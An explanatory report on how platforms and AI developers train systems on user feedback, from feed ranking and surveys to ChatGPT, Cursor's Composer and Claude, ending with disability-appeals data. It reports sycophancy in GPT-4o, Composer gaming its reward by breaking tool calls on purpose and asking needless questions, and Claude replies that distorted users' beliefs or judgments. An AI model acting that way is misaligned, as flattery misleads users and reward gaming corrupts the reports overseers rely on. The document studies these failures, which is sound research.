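In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Staff proposed lowering the weight of angry reactions that year, but the company did not adopt the change worldwide. Further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. After the weight went to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The article doesn't include the size of these reductions. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokesperson,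 said the company continued to study which content creates negative experiences so that it could show less of it.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that the coverage had ignored the "love" reaction. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so at equal weights love reactions added about 25 times as many points in total. But a ranking depends on differences between posts. Because angry reactions are concentrated on certain posts, they could make up a tiny share of all points and still push a political attack above a holiday photo, as in the example.

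Merrill and Oremus also describe a penalty that failed. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which was enough to demote an average post with a score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion, so a post could lose half its score and still appear at the top of the feed. A constraint, such as barring these posts from the first 50 places, would have worked whatever the score.

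### From watch time to survey answers

YouTube has changed its main measure of success more than once. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube explains that it once treated clicks as a sign of satisfaction, but learned in 2011 that people often clicked on misleading titles and then didn't watch. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people can stay up late watching videos they later regret.

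YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never rate a video, so YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. It uses the predictions, along with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, to decide what to recommend.

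Surveys can add information that behaviour lacks. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than two million survey answers from a large commercial platform. People who gave an item a higher rating had typically watched or read more of it, but people who had finished the same proportion often gave very different ratings. The researchers, most of them at Google, then trained a recommender on a reward that combined engagement with predicted survey answers. In live tests, it produced more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones than a version rewarded for engagement alone.

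However, the people who answer surveys are not typical. An earlier Google study, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, found that about 2% of users responded, and that satisfied users responded more often than dissatisfied ones. Suppose 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied viewers see a survey, and 3% of the satisfied viewers and 1% of the dissatisfied ones answer it. The company gets 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, and concludes that 75% of viewers are satisfied when half are.

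The researchers corrected for this with inverse-probability weighting, as in the insurer's audit, using a second model to predict each person's chance of answering. In the example, each good rating stands for about 33 viewers and each bad one for 100, which restores the true figure of 50%. Very large weights make training unstable, so the researchers capped them, which left some of the bias in place. In a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying experiences, especially among people who seldom answer surveys.

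As with an insurer's reweighted appeals, the result will still be wrong if a bad video makes someone less likely to answer and nothing in the company's records predicts this. YouTube checks its predictions against answers held out of training, but those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

Even a perfect satisfaction survey wouldn't measure accuracy, since, as YouTube acknowledges, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube uses trained human evaluators to assess whether videos are authoritative or harmful, and a model extends their judgments to the whole site. YouTube demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules. It reports that after it began demoting these videos in 2019, US watch time from recommendations of them on channels the viewer didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. When it demoted tabloid-style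 videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, so recommending better content doesn't always reduce engagement.

### Whether "dislike" changes the feed

Users can also object to a recommendation directly. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a study of YouTube's controls based on 22,722 volunteers and nearly 568 million recommended videos. The volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that the extension randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history" signal, while in the fifth it sent nothing.

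Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a video someone had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. They counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. Compared with giving no feedback, clicking "dislike" prevented 12% of bad recommendations and "not interested" prevented 11% (Android Central, *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*). Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29% (Washington Examiner, *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*), and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% (Popular Science, *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*).

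Bad recommendations were fairly rare even in the group that sent no feedback, where Mozilla estimated that about 23 of every 1,000 recommendations were too similar to a rejected video. If the percentages apply to all recommendations, a dislike would reduce this to about 20 and "don't recommend channel" to about 13.

YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said the study "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". She said the controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's measure, since someone who rejects one horror compilation may still like horror films. But it doesn't apply to "don't recommend channel", which is meant to stop recommendations from a specific channel. With that control, the share of recommendations from the rejected channel fell from 0.4% to 0.1%, so it usually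 worked but not always. Some users who still got these recommendations may have gone back to the channel on their own, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, pointed out that the volunteers may not have been typical users and that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effects could differ for other people.

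The controls also depend on people finding them. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 US adults and found that 44% didn't know the "not interested" button existed. After excluding the heaviest users, Mozilla found that its more visible button roughly doubled feedback, from 23 to 50 submissions per 1,000 videos watched. People with this button did not watch fewer videos.

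### What Twitter users wanted to see

If people's behaviour and the buttons they press are both poor guides to what they want, a platform could ask them about every post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

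A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, without letting the person see them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because everyone rated both sets, differences between people couldn't distort the comparison. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

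The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied among the newest tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
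| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So at least for politics, the algorithm was increasing engagement with tweets people said they wanted less. It also made readers feel more of every emotion the researchers measured, including happiness.

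The researchers then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

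Changing how the system broke ties seemed to help. Many tweets had the same score, and the first version ordered them at random. When the researchers put the less hostile of these tweets first instead, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. This method gives users' wishes priority and applies a second objective only where users are indifferent.

The feeds came from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had chosen for engagement. With more tweets to choose from, people might have picked polite ones from their political opponents. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The changes in opinion were immediate reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues note that a large experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months found no significant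 effect on how they felt about the other side.

### Surveys and written requests in 2025 and 2026

Platforms still rely mainly on behaviour, but several now routinely train on surveys. YouTube's Todd Beaupré told an interviewer in 2025 that the company wants to know how users "feel about the time they're spending", according to Search Engine Journal. TikTok asks some users whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, whether it is sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise unsuitable. After TikTok added the predicted answers to its ranking formula, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These gains are modest but fairly convincing because they appeared in feedback other than the survey itself.

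The Chinese video app Kuaishou shows some viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those viewers respond, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing these answers, the researchers used the answers to train a separate part of the model, then used that part to adjust the main ranking.

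In a week-long live test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent. The survey question appears while the video is still playing, so it can't detect regret an hour later. Li and colleagues found that satisfied viewers also watch and interact more, which gives some support for the survey's validity. But the survey is most useful where it disagrees with behaviour, and this check can't show which is right in those cases.

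Some platforms now let people describe what they want in ordinary language. In December 2025 Instagram began showing US users the topics its algorithm had inferred they liked in short videos, and let them type in others they wanted to see more or less of. On Threads, which Meta also owns, users can adjust their feed for three days by posting a request that begins "Dear Algo". Users can express things in a written request that they can't with a dislike, such as that they enjoy football but haven't yet watched last night's match.

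The company still has to decide how much weight to give a request relative to the rest of the score. If the weight is small, typing a sentence may change the feed no more than pressing "not interested" did. The company could test this with Mozilla's method by applying the requests of a randomly chosen half of users, ignoring those of the other half, and comparing what the two groups see. If requests work, people can also use them to remove their political opponents from the feed, which is roughly what happened when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted.

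## AI assistants trained on live user reactions

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, an AI assistant writes something new each time, so training it on users' reactions can change its tone, its advice and how readily it admits a mistake. Experiments with simulated users have shown that such training can go badly wrong. OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic have each published records of how real users reacted to their assistants, which help show whether the same thing happens in everyday products.

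### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024, and over the next year OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers started with a model that had learned to predict text and trained it on examples of ideal responses. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on the company's reward signals. They often tested many small changes separately before combining them in one model.

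OpenAI's April 2025 update changed how its model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

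OpenAI didn't give the weights, but invented numbers can show how changes that look harmless add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one. If a new signal favours the flattering answer by 0.12, the honest answer still scores higher, so testing that change alone wouldn't reveal a problem. Two such signals together favour the flattering answer by 0.24, and training starts to reward flattery. OpenAI similarly reported that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

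OpenAI said the new model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised virtually any idea and that users had seen it support delusions and destructive plans.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs formal tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation. The April model generally did well on them, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect sycophancy towards ordinary users.

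OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. These users seemed to like it. But the new reward was also based on thumbs ratings, so the test partly repeated a judgment already used in training. It could confirm that the model pleased people, but not that it gave them good answers.

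The best warning came from staff who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly raised sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The company weighed their doubts against users' reactions and released the model. A New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees makes the warning sound clearer. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about that spring's model, but the company overruled them because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

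OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. It watched early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback therefore helped cause the fault and, within days, helped expose it. Feedback after the release probably exposed the fault partly because users could compare the responses they received. Someone who is told that their business idea is brilliant may simply believe it and click thumbs-up, but they have reason to doubt the praise once they see strangers post the same praise for much worse ideas. Users could also identify the fault in written complaints, and they described the flattery as "cartoonish".

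An earlier sign had come from users who weren't complaining. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A company that looked only for dissatisfied users would have counted these emails as good news. They arrived before the April update, so restoring the previous version probably didn't solve the whole problem.

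### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. That should help when users can later see the results of bad advice, but it should help less when the chatbot has changed their views.

Three days later the company made more specific promises. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It would also block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even if A/B tests looked good. This last promise matters most, because it stops the company from accepting such problems in exchange for better ratings. But it depends on managers being willing to hold back a popular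 model because a few testers dislike it, which they were unwilling to do in April.

Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. By August, OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term.

### The return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-5 model and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Within hours, VentureBeat reported, users were complaining that GPT-5 was cold, uncreative and robotic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and the company brought the old model back for paying users. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, while Fortune (2026) dates Altman's announcement to days after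 the launch. Altman said OpenAI would consider how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it, and promised "plenty of notice", according to ITPro.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that the protest contained two complaints. Some subscribers needed more time to move their work, such as brainstorming for creative projects, to another model. They were the best judges of that need, and keeping GPT-4o for a while met it. Subscribers also preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. This complaint was about how OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to behave, and bringing back an old model couldn't settle it. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a revised personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

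It's less obvious that the company should have given users the style they asked for. A few months earlier it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for flattering users, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred an adviser that took their side. Some of what users missed may have been sycophancy. But an assistant can be warm and still disagree, so a separate warmth setting is sensible, provided turning it up doesn't also make the model more likely to agree with users. A company can check this by asking the model the same factual questions at each setting.

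The protest also shows that a vocal minority can change a product decision. OpenAI described the people who had asked for GPT-4o as a subset of its subscribers. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on February 13 and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. It could also still represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so if half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be over 400,000.

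The complaints had conveyed how much GPT-4o mattered to each of those people, which usage figures don't measure. OpenAI acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some of them. It gave them 15 days' notice, but said business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant and trains its own model, Composer, to write and change programs. Companies usually train such models on simulated tasks, which can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly easily, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train Composer on real users instead.

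Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from people using it. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The company then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. The company says that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it does any good.

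In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, an edit survival rate of 70% would rise to about 71.6%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, so it's hard to know how reliable such small differences are.

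The company also described two ways Composer learned to raise its reward without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, the model has to make a "tool call" in the correct format. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task and thereby avoid a bad score.

Suppose that an edit the user keeps earns 1 point and one the user rejects loses 1. If the model has a 30% chance of success, an attempt is worth −0.4 points on average:

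(0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × −1) = −0.4

Nobody scores a broken call, so it is worth 0, and the model does better by deliberately breaking the call than by making an honest attempt. This is a form of selective labels in which the model's own behavior determines which of its results are recorded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, an honest attempt is again the better choice.

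Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't penalise every question. When monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline.

An insurer could face the same problem. If it penalises its software for overturned denials but not for requesting more paperwork from doctors, the software can avoid the penalty by requesting more paperwork every time. Few denials would be overturned, but patients would wait longer for decisions.

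### Edits that users keep and edits that are correct

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat successfully in real use than in a simulation. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is nothing outside the simulation to check that score against. Programmers trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. "If our reward truly captures what users want", they write, then raising the reward must produce a better model.

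In both reported cases, the reward failed to capture what users wanted. The company noticed Composer's needless questions because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. Irritated users may have helped it notice, but their reactions hadn't stopped the behaviour from spreading.

Users can also keep wrong edits. Suppose one version of a model makes 100 edits, of which 80 are correct, and users keep all the correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The next version makes 79 correct edits and 21 wrong ones, but its mistakes are harder to see, so users keep all the correct ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The number of edits they keep rises from 90 to 93, although the model has become slightly worse. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators mistook their model's wrong programs for correct ones more often after the model was trained.

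Cursor's users are probably harder to fool than those evaluators, because they run their own code, build on it and suffer when it breaks. It's also a good idea to measure whether an edit stays in the code rather than whether the user accepts it at first, because a programmer who finds a bug that afternoon will remove the edit. In these respects programming is much better suited to training on user reactions than health insurance is.

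At the time, Composer received its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. It may harm customers who never see the code. Edits can also stay in a project because the programmer abandoned it, and dissatisfied messages may stop because a frustrated user left. Cursor's tests before each release offer some protection if they include the kinds of mistakes that users miss. Auditing a random sample of the edits that users kept would be a more direct check.

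OpenAI began its rollback about four days after it began the release, and in that time Cursor could release as many as 19 versions of Composer. Rapid updates let Cursor repair a fault on the day it finds it, but a fault that nobody notices can also grow through many rounds of training. Cursor expects future versions of Composer to work alone for hours at a time. Users would then respond less often, but they would be judging a finished piece of work, so each response should be more informative.

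### Half a million rated Claude conversations

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to find out whether users approve of conversations that could harm them. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- Claude could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming that relatives or a government agency are spying on the user.
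- It could replace the user's value judgments, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" and saying that the user must leave.
- It could take over the user's actions, for example by writing every message in a romance, which the user then sends unchanged.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded each risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share in all rated conversations.

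| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk to beliefs | Above average |
| Moderate or severe risk to value judgments | Above average |
| Moderate or severe risk to actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs of a value judgment that wasn't really the user's | Well below average |
| Signs of an action that went against the user's values | Well below average |

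Ratings seem to reveal this kind of harm only when the user has recognised it. People who have come to believe in a conspiracy don't think Claude has misled them, so they have no reason to complain. The low ratings in the last two rows are less surprising than they look, because the researchers often identified those cases from expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

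The study can't establish that the risky behaviour caused the high ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. A lonely user might have liked any reply that was kind. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so the mix of topics is unlikely to explain it. The grading was also imprecise. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and the one-level difference between "mild" and "moderate" decided whether a conversation counted as risky.

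Such conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk to the user's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. A company that looked only at its average rating, or tested its chatbot mainly on programming, could easily miss these risks.

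### A rise that ratings cannot explain

Risky conversations also became more common in the rated data over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The increase continued gradually for months, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the models or any other single cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

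The share of rated conversations that are risky could rise even if the risky conversations hadn't changed. Suppose that 1,000 people each rate a conversation, 400 of them because the chatbot made an ordinary mistake, and that 20 of the other 600 conversations are risky. If a better model makes 300 fewer ordinary mistakes and those 300 people no longer leave ratings, 20 of the remaining 700 rated conversations are risky, so the share rises from 2% to 2.9%. A random sample of all conversations would avoid this problem, but Anthropic couldn't track one for the whole year because it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

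### Whether a reward model shares users' tastes

High ratings do harm only if they influence training, and companies seldom train a chatbot on users' ratings alone. The researchers therefore tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had an AI model write 3,600 conversations in which the user invites a risky reply, for example by asking Claude to settle a moral question, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another model marked those that took over the user's judgment.

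The reward model then scored the answers in groups of different sizes, and the highest-scoring answer in each group was selected. Selecting the best of 32 answers amplifies any bias in the scores more than selecting the better of two. If the model had tended to score risky answers higher or lower than others, their share of the selected answers would have risen or fallen as the groups grew, but it hardly changed.

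This is more reassuring than the thumbs data, since training on this reward model wouldn't obviously make Claude worse, though it wouldn't make Claude much better either. The reward model sometimes chose a risky answer when a safer one was available, so a company that wants safer answers has to reward them explicitly. The test also has weaknesses, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts and the model that graded the answers sometimes treated near-identical ones differently.

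### What companies said about user feedback in 2026

None of the three companies concluded that it should ignore its users, and Cursor was training directly on its users' reactions. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role in training chatbots, though developers now add training examples generated from written principles. They recommend rewarding long-term results for the user as well as immediate satisfaction, and suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users. They also want user interviews and studies that follow people across several conversations, because a single transcript rarely shows what someone did next.

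OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and argued that standard tests don't always catch problems in these areas. Asking users makes sense because they know best whether a chatbot's tone annoys them. But the April 2025 update was also meant to improve the chatbot's personality, so a company that adjusts tone in response to feedback still needs to check that accuracy hasn't suffered.

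OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but that didn't prevent the faulty update. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published in March 2026, Guo and Wolfe presented tests of how well models follow the Spec and said that OpenAI revises it as it collects feedback from the community. This feedback reaches the model only after somebody decides that it deserves a change in the rules. That is slower than a reward based on thumbs ratings, but it lets the company reject bad ideas.

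In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the Spec, a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI is equally critical of a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants.

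The Spec's example is a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can mention this and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided against sending it. This is one answer to Carroll and colleagues' question of whether a system should serve the user's present preferences or later ones. OpenAI wants the model to consider both and leave the choice to the user. The approach works well for an email, but it's harder to apply if months of conversation with the model have already shaped what the user would think on reflection.

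OpenAI also added guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In 2025 the company had found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could also help a model single out vulnerable users, as notes did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

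Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers OpenAI's new Model Spec similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Writing down a principle doesn't ensure that training rewards it. A useful test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one without, and compare how often each agrees with users who are wrong. Unlike the A/B test of April 2025, this comparison wouldn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

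## Appeal and complaint records in benefits, insurance, finance and content moderation

The appeal records of benefits agencies and insurers come from reviewers who checked decisions against the rules, unlike chatbot ratings, which come from users. A few organisations have used such records to change how they make decisions, but many have only settled individual cases.

### Coding why judges' decisions came back

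When a judge denies someone US Social Security disability benefits, that person can ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the decision. The Council can turn the appeal down, decide the case itself or return it to the judge (a remand). For a long time, the Council learned little from this work. Ray and Lubbers (2015) write in *A Government Success Story* that the most common reasons for remands hardly changed over the years, so remands were evidently not teaching judges to avoid mistakes. Theirs is an insider's account, since Ray was a senior Council judge who played a central part in the programme they describe.

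The Council's members had many anecdotes about judges' errors but no data. In March 2008 they began using an electronic questionnaire. They had drawn the agency's rules as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes, and the questions followed its branches. The questionnaire grew to more than 500 questions, but staff answered only those that applied to the case. For example, if a judge had rejected a doctor's opinion without explaining why, the reviewer recorded that error. Like Amazon's appeal system, the questionnaire recorded the reason for a reversal as well as the result.

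Analysts could then see where each error was most common. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one of the Council's heat maps, a table with a row for each reason for remand and a column for each court. Darker cells mean more remands. The Council made similar maps of its hearing offices. One dark cell suggests that a single office misunderstands a rule, while a row dark all the way across suggests that the rule itself is unclear.

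For errors by particular judges, the Council wrote short training modules and attached them to "How MI Doing?" (MI stands for "management information"), an online tool that shows judges why their cases were sent back. When nearly all judges had trouble with the same rule, the Council proposed clearer wording. According to the agency's inspector general, the appeals data contributed to changes in regulations and to a new ruling on how judges should assess symptoms such as pain. Appeals therefore helped change the rules that judges apply, which is the closest equivalent to changing an objective function in a system of human decisions.

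People seldom contest an award of benefits, so the Council also began randomly sampling awards, about 3,500 to 7,100 a year. This improved on the reviews of the early 1980s, which focused on the judges who approved claims most often. As of 2015, the Council also hoped to sample refusals that nobody had appealed, but had not yet done so.

The agency later used the coded data to help build software that checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of problem. Both the software and the questionnaire mainly test whether a judge followed the required steps and explained the result. A judge can do both and still refuse someone who is too ill to work, so a fall in coded errors doesn't necessarily mean more decisions were correct.

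### Fewer remands, then more

Ray and Lubbers report that remands fell from 21.8% of the appeals the Council dealt with in 2010 to 14.3% in 2014. The Social Security Administration's *AC Grant Review Actions as a Percentage of All AC Dispositions* gives later figures, up to 2025. These also include the smaller number of cases that the Council decided itself after granting review.

| Fiscal year | Appeals dealt with | Reviews granted | Share granted |
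|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 102,062 | 25,457 | 24.9% |
| 2012 | 166,020 | 35,135 | 21.2% |
| 2014 | 162,280 | 26,167 | 16.1% |
| 2017 | 160,776 | 19,460 | 12.1% |
| 2019 | 144,193 | 24,287 | 16.8% |
| 2024 | 73,834 | 14,258 | 19.3% |
| 2025 | 84,045 | 14,144 | 16.8% |

The share of appeals in which the Council granted review halved in seven years and then partly recovered. Judges may have made fewer mistakes up to 2017, but the Council may also have become less inclined to find them. In the first two years, the number of reviews granted rose by 38%, and the share fell only because the Council processed 63% more appeals.

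The Council also had new productivity standards. Cases completed per staff member rose from 94 in 2009 to 161 in 2017. Two Council judges must approve a remand, but one officer can usually turn down an appeal, so anyone short of time has a reason to turn it down. In a 2015 Government Executive profile, *Making a Case for Numbers*, Ray acknowledged that staff worried that quality would drop if productivity rose.

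Federal courts provide an outside check on the Council because people can sue after it turns them down. If the Council had been rejecting good appeals to save time, the courts should have sent more cases back. In Ray and Lubbers's figures, court remands fell from 49.5% of new cases in 2010 to 37.2% in 2013, then rose to 47.4% in 2014. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council Workloads* (2022) instead reports remands as a share of court decisions, and that share rose from 43% in 2014 to 55% in 2020.

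This doesn't prove that the agency's decisions got worse. Fewer than 20,000 people a year sue, and they are not typical. The courts have sent back about half of these cases for decades. A 2016 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, concluded that the courts would continue to rule against the agency often even if both were doing their jobs adequately. Still, the courts' record shows no lasting improvement like the one in the Council's own figures.

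The reasons for remands have also been slow to change. In the Social Security Administration's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC*, the most common reason in 2010 was that the judge had inadequately assessed how a mental disorder limited the claimant's ability to work. It made up 6.3% of all reasons that year and 9.4% in 2013. It was still the most common in 2021, at 5.9%, before falling to 2.5% in 2024. Courts most often remanded cases because the judge hadn't properly explained a disagreement with the claimant's own doctor. After years of feedback, this still accounted for 13% of court remands in 2020, compared with 16% in 2014.

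These figures are shares of all the reasons given, so an error can become rarer without its share falling. The lists also include reasons that aren't errors by the judge. New evidence made up 7% of the Council's reasons in 2016, and 3% in 2018 concerned people who missed a hearing because the agency sent the notice to the wrong address.

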